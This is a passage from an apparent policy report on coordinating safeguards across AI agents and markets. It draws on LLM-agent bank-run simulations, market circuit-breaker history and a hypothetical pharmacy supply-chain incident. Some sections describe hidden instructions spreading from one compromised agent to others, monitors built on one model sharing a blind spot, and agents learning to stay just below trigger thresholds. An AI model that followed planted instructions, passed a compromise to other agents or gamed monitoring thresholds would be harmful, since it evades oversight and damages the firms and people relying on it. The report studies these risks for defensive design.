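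The promises also gave agents fresher information, because agents could learn about new promises before deciding, whereas ordinary financial news reached them one round late. Fu and colleagues did not separate the effect of this information from the effect of the promise.

Still, runs remained common when the researchers gave the bank more cash and better returns. Without promises, only 3 of 20 bank-run simulations succeeded. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned that AI agents could speed up real deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

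The results of these experiments probably extend to safeguards, though this is untested. An owner could turn an agent's judgement about when to withdraw into a rule, such as "withdraw if more than a tenth of deposits leave in one round". Withdrawals would affect the bank in the same way, and the rule would prevent the agent from reconsidering if other depositors promised to stay.

### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

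Experiments of this kind cover a few agents and situations. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) developed a mathematical theory of large populations of agents built on the same AI model. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and represents only their own views. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the theory to real data as an open problem. The simple examples that follow also use invented numbers, except for the forecasting result.

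Suppose each of 10,000 agents makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, the share of agents that fail on a given day will almost always be between 0.7% and 1.3%. Now suppose all the agents rely on one AI model, and a fault in it makes every agent fail on one day in 1,000. Adding more agents would make the share that fail on ordinary days more predictable, but they would still all fail on the day of the fault.

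Nagaraj and Lee measure risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. They show that when agents share a model, adding more agents cannot reduce expected shortfall below a certain level.

The forecasting result from Wang and Saxena's review suggests how strong such a limit can be. If every pair among *n* forecasters has the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

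*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If ten forecasters are worth only 1.4 independent ones, then *ρ* is about 0.68. By the same formula, a thousand of them would be worth only about 1.5. The arithmetic applies to any group of agents that tend to be wrong together, although forecasting errors are not the same as trading losses.

Adding agents can even increase the danger. A larger population is a better target if each additional agent adds to the attacker's gain but not to the effort of finding the shared fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the floor then rises with the number of agents.

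Agents can also pass a fault to one another, for instance through a message with hidden instructions that change what the reader does. As with forced selling, the fault can spread widely if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, and otherwise it dies out. Suppose ten agents read each message. If 8% of readers follow the instructions, each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average, and the chain ends after about five agents in total. If 12% follow them, the average is 1.2, and the fault can spread through much of the population.

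Wang and Saxena estimated from published success rates for hidden instructions that one compromised agent could start an outbreak, and that a channel with ten readers may be enough. They concluded that this could happen even among agents built on the leading model that best resisted such attacks in one test.

Firms can reduce the spread of a compromise between agents by limiting which agents can contact one another and by using models that do not share the same weakness. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that a compromised agent might also persuade others through ordinary messages. If persuasion can spread by itself, blocking the technical route will not stop it. Even if firms contained the spread, some risk would remain, because a fault in a shared model can affect every agent without passing between them.

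Agents can fail together even when nothing is faulty or compromised. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that are more likely to act when others do, so each agent's reaction increases the reactions of the rest. If agents depend more on one another under stress, they gain a common cause of failure even without a shared shock. This part of the theory is the closest to interacting safeguards, because a loss limit that tightens when other firms withdraw creates this kind of dependence.

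### Monitors with the same blind spot

Adding more monitors helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three. But if all three use the same AI model, and that model misclassifies 8% of harmful actions as normal, at least 8% get past all three. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not lower that minimum.

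Nagaraj and Lee call this a detection floor. It also affects safeguards that act on a monitor's alarm. Ten firms could each have a shutdown control that works perfectly in tests, but if they all relied on the same model to raise the alarm and it failed to do so, none of the controls would activate.

The theory's most pessimistic result concerns events that are instant and irreversible. Suppose a disastrous transfer of money has a 0.1% chance of happening each day. The chance of it happening within a year is about 31%. A monitor that notices the transfer only once it is complete doesn't reduce that chance. Halving the agents' opportunities to make such a transfer would halve the daily chance and lower the yearly chance to about 17%.

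Nagaraj and Lee prove that in such a case, every method of monitoring or intervening while agents run gives the same probability of disaster. Only changes made in advance help, such as removing an agent's ability to take the action. The proof assumes that nothing the safeguard does while the system is running affects how often the irreversible event occurs, a condition they call commit-exogeneity. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the practical question is which real events fit it.

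An irreversible cryptocurrency transfer comes close, but Knight Capital's losses do not, because an earlier stop would have prevented most of them. Owners can also change which events fit. For example, if a payment service holds large transfers for an hour, a monitor has time to cancel them. If several small errors usually come before the large one, a safeguard that stops the agent after the first error does reduce how often the disaster occurs.

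### How strong the evidence is for each mechanism

The evidence is much weaker for AI agents than for markets, and it varies between mechanisms. In the table, "shown" means an experiment with agents based on AI models produced the interaction. "Plausible" means there is evidence for an important part of the interaction, either from AI agents or from the software they depend on. "Untested" means neither FRAIL nor Wang and Saxena's market included the relevant conditions. Forced selling and the rush before a halt have separate rows because the evidence for them differs.

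| Mechanism | Grade for AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms stop at different moments | Plausible | Each withdrawal in FRAIL made the remaining agents worse off, but the agents had no fixed limits and did not act as market makers |
| A halt removes a reference price | Untested | Neither experiment cut off a price that agents needed from another market |
| A pause pushes the load elsewhere | Plausible | Retries have overloaded ordinary cloud services, but agents in the experiments had no second bank or market to move to |
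| Forced selling triggers more forced selling | Shown, in simulation | Identical stop-losses usually caused a collapse in Wang and Saxena's market |
| Agents act early because they expect a halt | Plausible | FRAIL's depositors left while the bank could still pay, but they faced a possible failure, not a halt |
| A kill switch leaves unfinished work | Untested | Neither experiment stopped an agent while others were waiting for it to complete a task |

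Central banks are building simulations of their own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare portfolio managers based on language models with others that follow fixed rules, looking at how they interpret information, divide money between investments, and respond to constraints. According to a project poster, the researchers will also study whether agents amplify stress and will test interventions.

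The project was still in progress in June 2026 and had published no results. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank also told Parliament its work on AI agents in trading would focus on herding. A study of herding would show whether safeguards conflict only if the simulated managers had different loss limits and some of them supplied the liquidity that others rely on.

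At present, missing safeguards may be a bigger problem than conflicting ones. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss limit outside the model. Developers who notice this gap may well add an ordinary stop-loss, the safeguard that did the most damage in the simulation.

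Large financial firms give agents little freedom to trade. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions and 46% let them act within set limits, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades within the next year, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites a *Financial Times* story. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, so the percentages are rough.

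Ordinary investors have adopted AI trading agents faster. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US broker, had more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026. When they made their market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run after the fake headline. That is about 1% of Robinhood's total, but to have the same effect, those agents would all have to own the same share, respond to the headline in the same way and sell within a few minutes of one another.

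## How markets brought their halts into line

Exchanges coordinated their trading halts, so trading in a share, or in the whole market, now stops and restarts everywhere at about the same time. Each firm that trades on the exchanges still chooses its own loss limits and kill switch, and a joint halt helps with those private limits only indirectly.

### One halt for shares, options and futures

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. By the middle of the next day, heavy selling had stopped trading in many individual stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without consulting one another. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury and three financial regulators, called this a near shutdown of the markets.

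A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady concluded that shares, options and index futures were really one market. Its *Brady Report* (1988) recommended planning joint halts in advance rather than letting "chaos and system failure" stop trading. If shares alone had halted, people could have sold index futures instead, and arbitrage would not have kept the futures price in line with share prices.

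Two months after the report, the exchanges were still making rules without considering related markets, according to WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination*. NYSE, for example, barred arbitrageurs from its automated order system whenever the Dow moved 50 points, which weakened the link between shares and futures. But regulators had agreed on coordinated halts by June (Gould, 1988), and the exchanges adopted them that October.

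The thresholds have changed several times since:

| Rules | Index | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 points (about 12%), one hour | 400 points (about 19%), two hours | None |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 points (about 5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (about 8.5%), one hour | None |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, up to one hour | 20%, up to two hours or the rest of the day | 30%, rest of the day |
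| Approved in 2012, still in force | S&P 500 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

The original thresholds were set in points, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could trigger a halt. Regulators had expected to review them every quarter, but the exchanges did not raise them until January 1997. By then the Dow had roughly tripled, and a fall of 250 points was less than 4%.

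Two weeks before the first halt, Susan Phillips, a former head of the CFTC, questioned whether the scheme deserved its good reputation. She pointed out in *Circuit Breakers* (Phillips, 1997) that nobody had ever used it, so nobody had experience of restarting the market after a halt. On 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading, and the market closed early after the fall reached a second threshold.

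According to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market was running out of buyers. Although the two markets had halted together, people could still trade futures faster than shares once they reopened. The SEC staff thought the fear of an early close may therefore have moved selling into futures. Share prices then followed futures down to the second threshold.

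Two related safeguards had also stopped matching. In 1988 NYSE began diverting computerised orders into a separate file for five minutes whenever S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. It chose 12 points to match CME's price limit. CME later widened its limit to 15 points and then 25, but NYSE kept its threshold at 12. The President's Working Group counted 37 uses of the NYSE rule in 1997 alone, and the diverted orders had never been unbalanced enough to justify halting a share.

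The heads of the Working Group's four agencies generally believed that markets work best without such constraints and should halt only during declines "of historic proportions". The 1998 thresholds reflected that view, and they were too loose to halt trading on 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% that day, short of the 10% threshold, and most of the fall came after 2:30 p.m., when even a 10% fall would no longer have stopped trading. The current thresholds are a compromise between the 1997 and 1998 levels, and the first two apply until 3:25 p.m.

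### From a fixed pause to a moving band

The flash crash also led to a joint trading halt for individual shares. From June 2010, if a share's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, every US venue stopped trading it for at least five minutes. The share's main listing exchange then held an auction to reopen trading. The rule first covered S&P 500 companies and expanded that September to about 1,000 large companies and some exchange-traded funds.

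This made all venues stop at the same time, but only after a price had already moved too far. A share worth $25 might trade once at $15 because someone mistyped an order. That trade would stand unless an exchange cancelled it, and everyone would have to stop trading for five minutes even if buyers were ready at $25. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) described several cases in which one erroneous trade had set off a pause. It recommended first blocking trades at extreme prices, and pausing only if no buyers or sellers returned within a short time.

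The exchanges proposed the replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The LULD Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, runs it.

Two central data processors calculate a band of allowed prices for each share from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either side:

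band = average price ± (5% × average price)

If the average is $25.00, nobody may trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the average falls to $24.00, the band becomes $22.80 to $25.20. The processors move the band at most once every 30 seconds, and only when the average has changed by at least 1%. The band is 10% for smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares. For large companies, it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

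Suppose the band starts at $23.75, so the mistyped sale at $15 could not take place. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second wait begins. If people buy all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel their offers, normal trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every venue, and collects orders for a reopening auction. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.

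Because the band follows the price, it stops sudden moves better than steady ones. Suppose a share falls 1.5% a minute and trades evenly throughout. Its price is about 3.7% below its five-minute average, and rarely more than 4.7% below the slightly older average used to set the current band. The share never reaches the 5% limit, even though it loses about 14% in ten minutes. The pause in Wang and Saxena's simulated market failed to trigger for the same reason. A steady fall may be a correct response to bad news, so allowing it isn't necessarily a flaw, but the band offers little protection against a slow cascade of forced sales.

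### Changes to reopening after August 2015

The new scheme had its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when trading paused in hundreds of funds, repeatedly in many of them. Afterwards, NYSE published a review based partly on interviews that the consulting firm McKinsey held with market makers. Many of the market makers said they would have bought more that morning if various safeguards had not held them back (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*).

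The market makers blamed the futures price limits, pauses in shares they wanted to use as hedges, restrictions on short selling, fear of a market-wide halt, and their own automated risk limits. They also worried that exchanges would cancel some of their trades as errors and leave others standing. Market makers have an interest in blaming rules instead of their own caution, but the list closely resembles the reasons firms gave for withdrawing in 2010. The pauses therefore still interacted with firms' own limits, even after exchanges had coordinated them.

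The review proposed that if sell orders still far outnumbered buy orders after five minutes, the listing exchange should extend the pause instead of reopening at an extreme price. It also proposed that exchanges should use the same auction rules, collect all the available orders in one auction, and have a price band ready before trading resumed. NYSE Arca, where most funds have their main listing, introduced automatic extensions itself. The SEC (2017) invited comments on an amendment to the joint scheme that dealt with reopening after a pause.

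Other venues now generally wait for the listing exchange to reopen, because their rules require a new price band before they resume trading. This makes the reopening auction more useful, since buyers and sellers can't trade elsewhere during it. It also means everyone depends on one exchange being able to reopen.

There is some evidence that extensions help. After the market-wide halts of March 2020, funds were less likely to pause again if their exchange could extend the reopening auction. But the exchanges without that option listed different funds, which may have been more volatile anyway. Nasdaq has since added extensions.

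S&P also corrected the fault that had kept its index too high in 2015, and now calculates the index from trades on all venues.

### Four halts in March 2020

As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days. The main official account is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request, with advice from large trading firms.

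| Date in 2020 | Time trading stopped | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On each day, NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index reached the threshold. When the index reached it, one of the data processors sent an alert, and the listing exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities. After 15 minutes they began their reopening auctions, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within another 15 minutes. The fourth reopening was the quickest, probably because the shares had already been trading for hours before the halt and firms had been through three reopenings in nine days.

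Futures halts were less automatic. CME did not receive the share market's data feed, so its staff listened for the announcement on the call and then stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. Around 4,400 futures and options contracts traded during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that they had reported after the halts.

Before three of the halts, index futures had already fallen overnight to CME's 5% limit, so traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares would open 5% or 8% down. CME raised the overnight limit to 7% that October, to match the first threshold for shares, and added a moving limit of 3.5%. It also agreed to reopen index futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares, to give traders a current price for the reopening auctions.

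The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. About as many shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions combined as in the opening auctions on ordinary January days, which suggests that buyers and sellers had not disappeared. This is only mildly reassuring, because investors wanted to trade much more than they had in January. Price swings also shrank after the auctions, but they might have done so without a halt.

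The Working Group found no evidence that early selling had pushed the index towards the 7% or 13% threshold. On 11 March the index fell 6.1% before turning around, and on 16 March it fell 12.2% without reaching 13%. After each halt, the index kept falling past 7% to a level that seemed unrelated to any threshold.

This is weak evidence against a magnet effect. A rush to sell near a threshold does not have to end at the threshold every time, and the index's path after a halt does little to explain why people sold before it. On 16 March, trading lasted one second before the halt. 18 March was the only day on which the index approached the threshold over several hours of normal trading. Chen and colleagues had futures data better suited to this question, and they found signs of the effect. The Working Group had no data on the 20% threshold and sensibly drew no conclusion about it.

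Its members were also judging a system that their own organisations ran or used. An SEC advisory subcommittee had proposed in 2016 to raise the first threshold to 10%, partly because of China's experience that January. The one person who served on both bodies changed their mind after March 2020.

Other studies are a little less favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, with more buying of the shares that had fallen most, and there were significant differences between exchanges in when trading resumed. The paper concluded overall that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, announced its own study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage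 Volatility* and emphasised that selling pressure eased after the halts. Investment Executive reported that the same research found wider gaps between bids and offers.

The March 2020 halts therefore show that thousands of securities can stop and restart trading together without serious confusion, but it is less certain that they left investors better off.

### Pauses in thinly traded shares

The joint scheme for single shares acts far more often than the market-wide halt. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 times when a price reached the edge of its band. About one in nine of these (10,763) led to a five-minute pause. In the other cases, people traded or cancelled orders within 15 seconds. This 15-second wait apparently avoids many unnecessary pauses, which was the main reason for adding it.

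Pauses rose by 22% from 2024 and were concentrated in less-traded shares. Smaller companies with a share price of at least $3 accounted for about 65% of the pauses but only 41% of the securities. Together, roughly 1,000 larger companies had about one pause every two or three days.

A large company's price usually reaches the band because something unusual has happened, but in a thinly traded share, one order from an impatient trader may be enough to move the price that far. A five-minute pause helps only if somebody notices it and sends an order, and few firms may be watching a very small company. The 2011 advisory committee wanted to exclude the least-traded shares, but the scheme covers them.

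The Operating Committee saw no need to change the bands. Its report mostly compares the number of pauses with the previous year's, so it can't show whether the paused shares ended up with better prices. But studies by the exchanges and the SEC during the trial period found that the scheme reduced volatility, according to Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026).

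### Bands for the night, and markets outside the scheme

Until recently the bands applied only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. Optiver, a market maker, praised the March 2020 halts in its position paper *Market-wide circuit breakers* but complained that no coordinated rules applied outside normal hours. This gap mattered more once the exchanges decided to open at night. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), several planned to start at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026.

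The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduced temporary night-time bands for the same date. They do not move with the price. The lower limit is 20% below the closing price or the 7:45 p.m. price, whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $100 and falls to $90 after bad news in the evening, people can trade it overnight between $72 and $120. (Cheap shares and funds that use borrowed money have wider bands.)

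Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of its band. The listing exchange can halt the share if it thinks the band is holding the price at the wrong level, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. The exchanges admitted in the filing that the bands could "inhibit price discovery to some degree", but considered this acceptable in return for blocking mistaken trades when few people are trading. The bands end at 4 a.m., before many companies publish their results, so that prices can respond freely to the news.

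A badly placed band should do little harm at first, because overnight trading made up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026. But the limits on shares and futures are mismatched again. If CME keeps the 7% overnight limit it adopted in 2020, index futures will stop falling at 7% while a fund that holds the same shares can fall 20%. The fund's market makers would then lose their main reference price when they need it most.

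The scheme covers some products only partly and others not at all. Options stop during a market-wide halt but have no price bands of their own. Currency dealers trade privately or on competing platforms in several countries, so when CME paused sterling futures in October 2016, nobody could pause the rest of the market. Crypto exchanges don't share a halt either, and some offer contracts that track company shares. A pause in the United States would not stop people from trading such a contract elsewhere while the share itself was halted.

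### Why coordination was possible

US share markets had advantages that currency and crypto markets lack. One regulator, the SEC, oversees every venue that trades US shares, including those run by brokers. Its rules explicitly allow competing exchanges to write a joint plan. Once the SEC approves the plan, every venue must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands, so none can attract business by staying open during a pause. New exchanges also join the plan. According to the SEC, the Texas Stock Exchange arranged to join before its planned opening in July 2026.

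The venues also rely on the same measurements. The processors publish the bands, and a new value of the S&P 500 comes out every second, so exchanges do not have to agree in the middle of a crash on how far prices have fallen. But one error could mislead them all. The 2021 Working Group called the index a "single point of failure" because S&P runs all three of the separate data centres that calculate it. S&P said it would arrange for an independent organisation to calculate a backup.

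Each share has a lead venue, the exchange where it has its main listing. That exchange declares the pause, runs the auction and sets the price at which the others resume. Without a lead venue, the exchanges could all stop together and then reopen at different prices.

The exchanges also have to practise. While preparing in 2019 to test the 20% halt, they found they had different plans for opening the next morning. They agreed on one procedure in March 2020, the month of the four real halts. Even so, trading firms were unsure at first whether each exchange would accept or cancel orders during a halt. The Working Group recommended that important firms take part in at least one test a year.

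Coordination has been weakest between shares and futures, which have separate regulators. After a sharp fall in October 1989, the SEC and CFTC studied essentially the same data and reached opposing conclusions, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC And CFTC Reports Clash Over October's Black Friday*. The two markets failed to align on NYSE's 12-point rule, CME's 5% overnight limit and the futures halt by telephone. Both sides wanted to cooperate and had done so since 1988, but the futures exchange still had to decide on each change separately, and some mismatches lasted for years.

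## Ways to coordinate safeguards across AI agents and firms

US exchanges could align their halts because they trade the same shares, use the same index and have the same regulator. AI agents from different firms may have nothing similar in common. A pharmacy's buying agent and a courier's booking agent measure different things, and each firm decides alone when to stop its agent. To coordinate their safeguards, firms have to agree on which warnings to share, who may stop whom, which safeguard acts first, what keeps running, whom to tell about a stop, how everyone restarts, and how to test these arrangements together.

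### One fault and three firms

A hypothetical incident shows what each choice would change. A pharmacy chain's agent orders medicines from a wholesaler, whose agent books a delivery for each order with a courier's agent. The chain normally places 60 orders an hour, and other pharmacies place 120. The courier can make 240 deliveries an hour.

Each firm has a sensible safeguard. The chain's software stops its agent at a spending cap and cancels the agent's recent orders. The courier suspends any customer that cancels more than a quarter of its bookings from the last ten minutes, because that can be a sign of fraud. The wholesaler stops selling once 20 orders are waiting for a delivery slot.

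| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | A software update makes the chain's agent send every order three times |
| 10:10 | The agent has placed 30 orders instead of 10 and reaches its spending cap, so the chain's software stops it and cancels all 30 |
| 10:10 | The wholesaler cancels 30 of the 50 deliveries it has booked since 10:00, and the courier suspends its account |
| 10:20 | Twenty orders from other pharmacies have no delivery slot, and the wholesaler stops selling to everyone |
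| 12:10 | The courier's staff finish their review and lift the suspension |

The chain had already cancelled the 20 surplus orders, but every pharmacy lost two hours of deliveries. Several small changes would have kept the courier's safeguard from acting:

| What changes | Bookings that count as cancelled | Does the courier suspend the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 50 (60%) | Yes |
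| The chain cancels only the duplicates | 20 of 50 (40%) | Yes |
| The chain's agent stops at 10:02 | 6 of 34 (18%) | No |
| The chain flags its cancelled orders, and the courier leaves them out | 0 of 20 | No |
| The courier waits until 10:20 and counts only new bookings | 0 of 20 | No |

### A shared warning, and the power to act on it

A shared danger signal keeps one firm's stop from looking like fraud or an attack to the next firm. In the incident, the chain could attach a short message to its cancellations to explain that its agent had been faulty since 10:00. But a dishonest customer could use the same message to excuse any cancellation, so the courier would at least need to know who sent it. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system that links each agent to an organisation, with each firm signing the records of what its agents did. A signature shows who vouched for a record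 but doesn't prove that the record is true, so the courier might also limit how many cancellations a customer can excuse in a month.

A marketplace could also monitor for danger signs that no single firm can see. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine agents trading in a controlled online economy with circuit breakers that would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group hoarding resources. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how many buyers' agents switch sellers at the same time.

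Both papers propose hiding the exact trigger thresholds, because agents might learn to stay just below them. The marketplace could still allow checks for conflicts between safeguards by publishing what it measures and what happens after a trigger, and by giving the exact thresholds only to an independent tester.

Firms also have to agree on who may stop whom. The courier suspended the wholesaler because it could not see that the chain was behind the cancellations. If each booking carried a code for the original buyer, the courier could refuse the chain's bookings and keep serving the other pharmacies, so the stop would not spread to firms that did nothing wrong. However, the courier would learn more about the wholesaler's business, even if the codes hid the buyers' names.

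A workable division of powers might let any firm stop its own agent or refuse to deal with someone else's, and let only the marketplace suspend an agent for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues go further and want authorised overseers, possibly including automated ones, to be able to stop an agent along with any work it has passed to others. That would deal with leftover work better than an ordinary kill switch, but a mistaken or stolen instruction would do more damage.

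### Which safeguard acts first, and how widely

Electrical engineers settled a similar question long ago by giving circuit breakers different delays. A short circuit on a street cable sends a surge of current through the breakers for the street, the neighbourhood and the town, so all three could trip. The street's breaker might therefore be set to act after a tenth of a second, the neighbourhood's after four tenths and the town's after seven tenths. If the street's breaker works, the current in the other two returns to normal before their delays run out, and only one street loses power. If it fails, the neighbourhood's breaker acts as a backup, but more people lose power.

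Engineers also grade protections by location. On a long transmission line, the device that controls a breaker can estimate the distance to a fault from the voltage and current. It typically acts at once if the fault is within the nearest 80% or so of the line. If the fault seems farther away, it waits a few tenths of a second, since another device is probably closer. The 80% limit leaves a margin for small measuring errors, which could otherwise make the device respond to a fault on the next line. The drawback of grading is that the breaker closest to the power source waits the longest, so a fault there also lasts the longest.

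In the pharmacy incident, the chain's limit could act within two minutes, the wholesaler could block that one buyer after five, and the courier could suspend the whole account only after another ten. Limit Up-Limit Down similarly waits 15 seconds before it pauses trading in a share. But the extra ten minutes would give a real fraudster time to make perhaps 50 more false bookings.

Grading works only if a narrow safeguard removes the condition that would trigger the wider ones. The street's breaker does this because opening it ends the surge. But when the chain stopped its agent, it caused the cancellations that the courier was measuring. In that situation, a delay helps only if the courier restarts its count, as in the last row of the table.

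Data centres in Virginia had protections that were not coordinated with the grid's. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid during a series of faults. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the loss mainly to an interaction between the two sets of protections. When a part failed on a transmission line, the grid's protection disconnected the line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. The fault had not cleared, so the attempts caused more short circuits. Voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

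Data centres have batteries and other backup systems to get them through such dips. Some data centres also count the dips and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute, staying on it until somebody reconnects them to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at that moment and did not return for hours. The lost demand came from about 60 connection points, which each lost between 2 and 85 megawatts (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*), so no single site was big enough to matter much.

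Better timing could have avoided most of the loss. The dips came in three pairs, and if more than a minute had separated each pair from the next, no one-minute period would have contained three dips. The sequence would have taken about 130 seconds instead of 82. NERC recommends that grid companies consider sensitive customers when they set these timings. However, longer gaps also delay the return of a line whose fault has cleared.

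In a larger event on 22 July 2026, one group of data centres triggered the safeguards of another. According to PJM, which runs the regional grid, data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid after a line failed. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which made data centres using another 1,099 megawatts disconnect. Net demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such drop PJM had experienced. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the sites' response to brief voltage disturbances as the likely cause. Neither event caused serious problems on the grid, and PJM brought the 2026 imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

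The proposals for AI agents also widen the response in stages. Tomašev and colleagues would begin by raising transaction costs or limiting requests for particular fast-moving agents, and end by pausing all non-essential activity. Reid and colleagues describe a similar range, from rate limits to pausing the whole shared system. Neither proposal specifies how long each stage should wait for the one before it, though the electrical example suggests that specifying this is essential.

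Some harm happens too quickly for a staged response. Nagaraj and Lee's result on instant, irreversible events means that firms sometimes have to slow the action itself. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays before market transactions and cooling-off periods before they become final. Both measures would also slow honest transactions.

Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She did not propose a design, but raised this as one of several questions for simulations to explore, along with whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents could take public policy goals into account. One difficulty with such a guardrail is that someone would have to establish within minutes whether faulty AI had caused the crash. Stock markets already have a halt that is easier to run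 because it is triggered by price alone, whatever the cause.

### What must keep running, and who must know

A kill switch can leave tasks unfinished, so a wide stop does less harm if it spares the work that other people cannot do without. Suppose a tenth of the pharmacies' orders, or 18 an hour, are for urgent medicines. The courier could accept up to 20 urgent bookings an hour even from a suspended account, and could always accept cancellations. A faulty agent might mark everything as urgent, but the limit would hold it to 20 bookings an hour, which could not do much harm.

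Tomašev and colleagues would pause only non-essential activity, but they don't say who decides what is essential. If each firm decides for itself, many will call their own work essential, and the pause will stop very little. The marketplace or a regulator would have to decide in advance which activities are essential.

Another option is for a different firm or a backup system to take over the interrupted work. Breeden asked whether banks need systems that would let one institution perform another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. She also raised the possibility of completely separate backup systems for key firms. She was discussing cyberattacks, but the same arrangements would help after a deliberate shutdown. They are expensive because the spare capacity is idle most of the time.

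Firms that depend on a stopped agent also need to know about the stop. Otherwise they may use old data, wait for an answer that never comes, or mistake the silence for an attack. A useful notice would give the time the agent stopped, the earlier actions that may be wrong, and the time of the next update. Firms would have to agree on what the terms in the notice mean. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations can attach different meanings to a term such as "deadline" or "authorised". Similarly, one firm might take "stopped" to mean that the agent will place no new orders, while another might take it to mean that every order has been cancelled.

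The notice also has to reach agents before they commit to anything. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that cuts its buying agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before agreeing would have prevented the deal.

A notice sent before the stop could cause the same kind of rush as an expected trading halt. Sending it after the stop has begun avoids that rush, although customers may still all move to another courier at once.

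### Restarting and testing together

When the courier lifts the suspension at 12:10, about 370 genuine orders are waiting, assuming no pharmacy has gone elsewhere. These include the ten that the chain cancelled along with the duplicates. The courier can make 60 deliveries an hour beyond normal demand, so the backlog takes just over six hours to clear however the firms restart. If all the agents submit their backlog at once, the courier must refuse most of it, and retries add to the load. If the wholesaler instead releases 60 waiting orders an hour, urgent ones first, the courier stays within its capacity.

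Staggering the restart therefore prevents a second overload but does not shorten the wait. Some firms also return before their competitors, so the order needs to be fair, perhaps random. NERC likewise advises electricity grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect, because a sudden return of demand is hard to balance.

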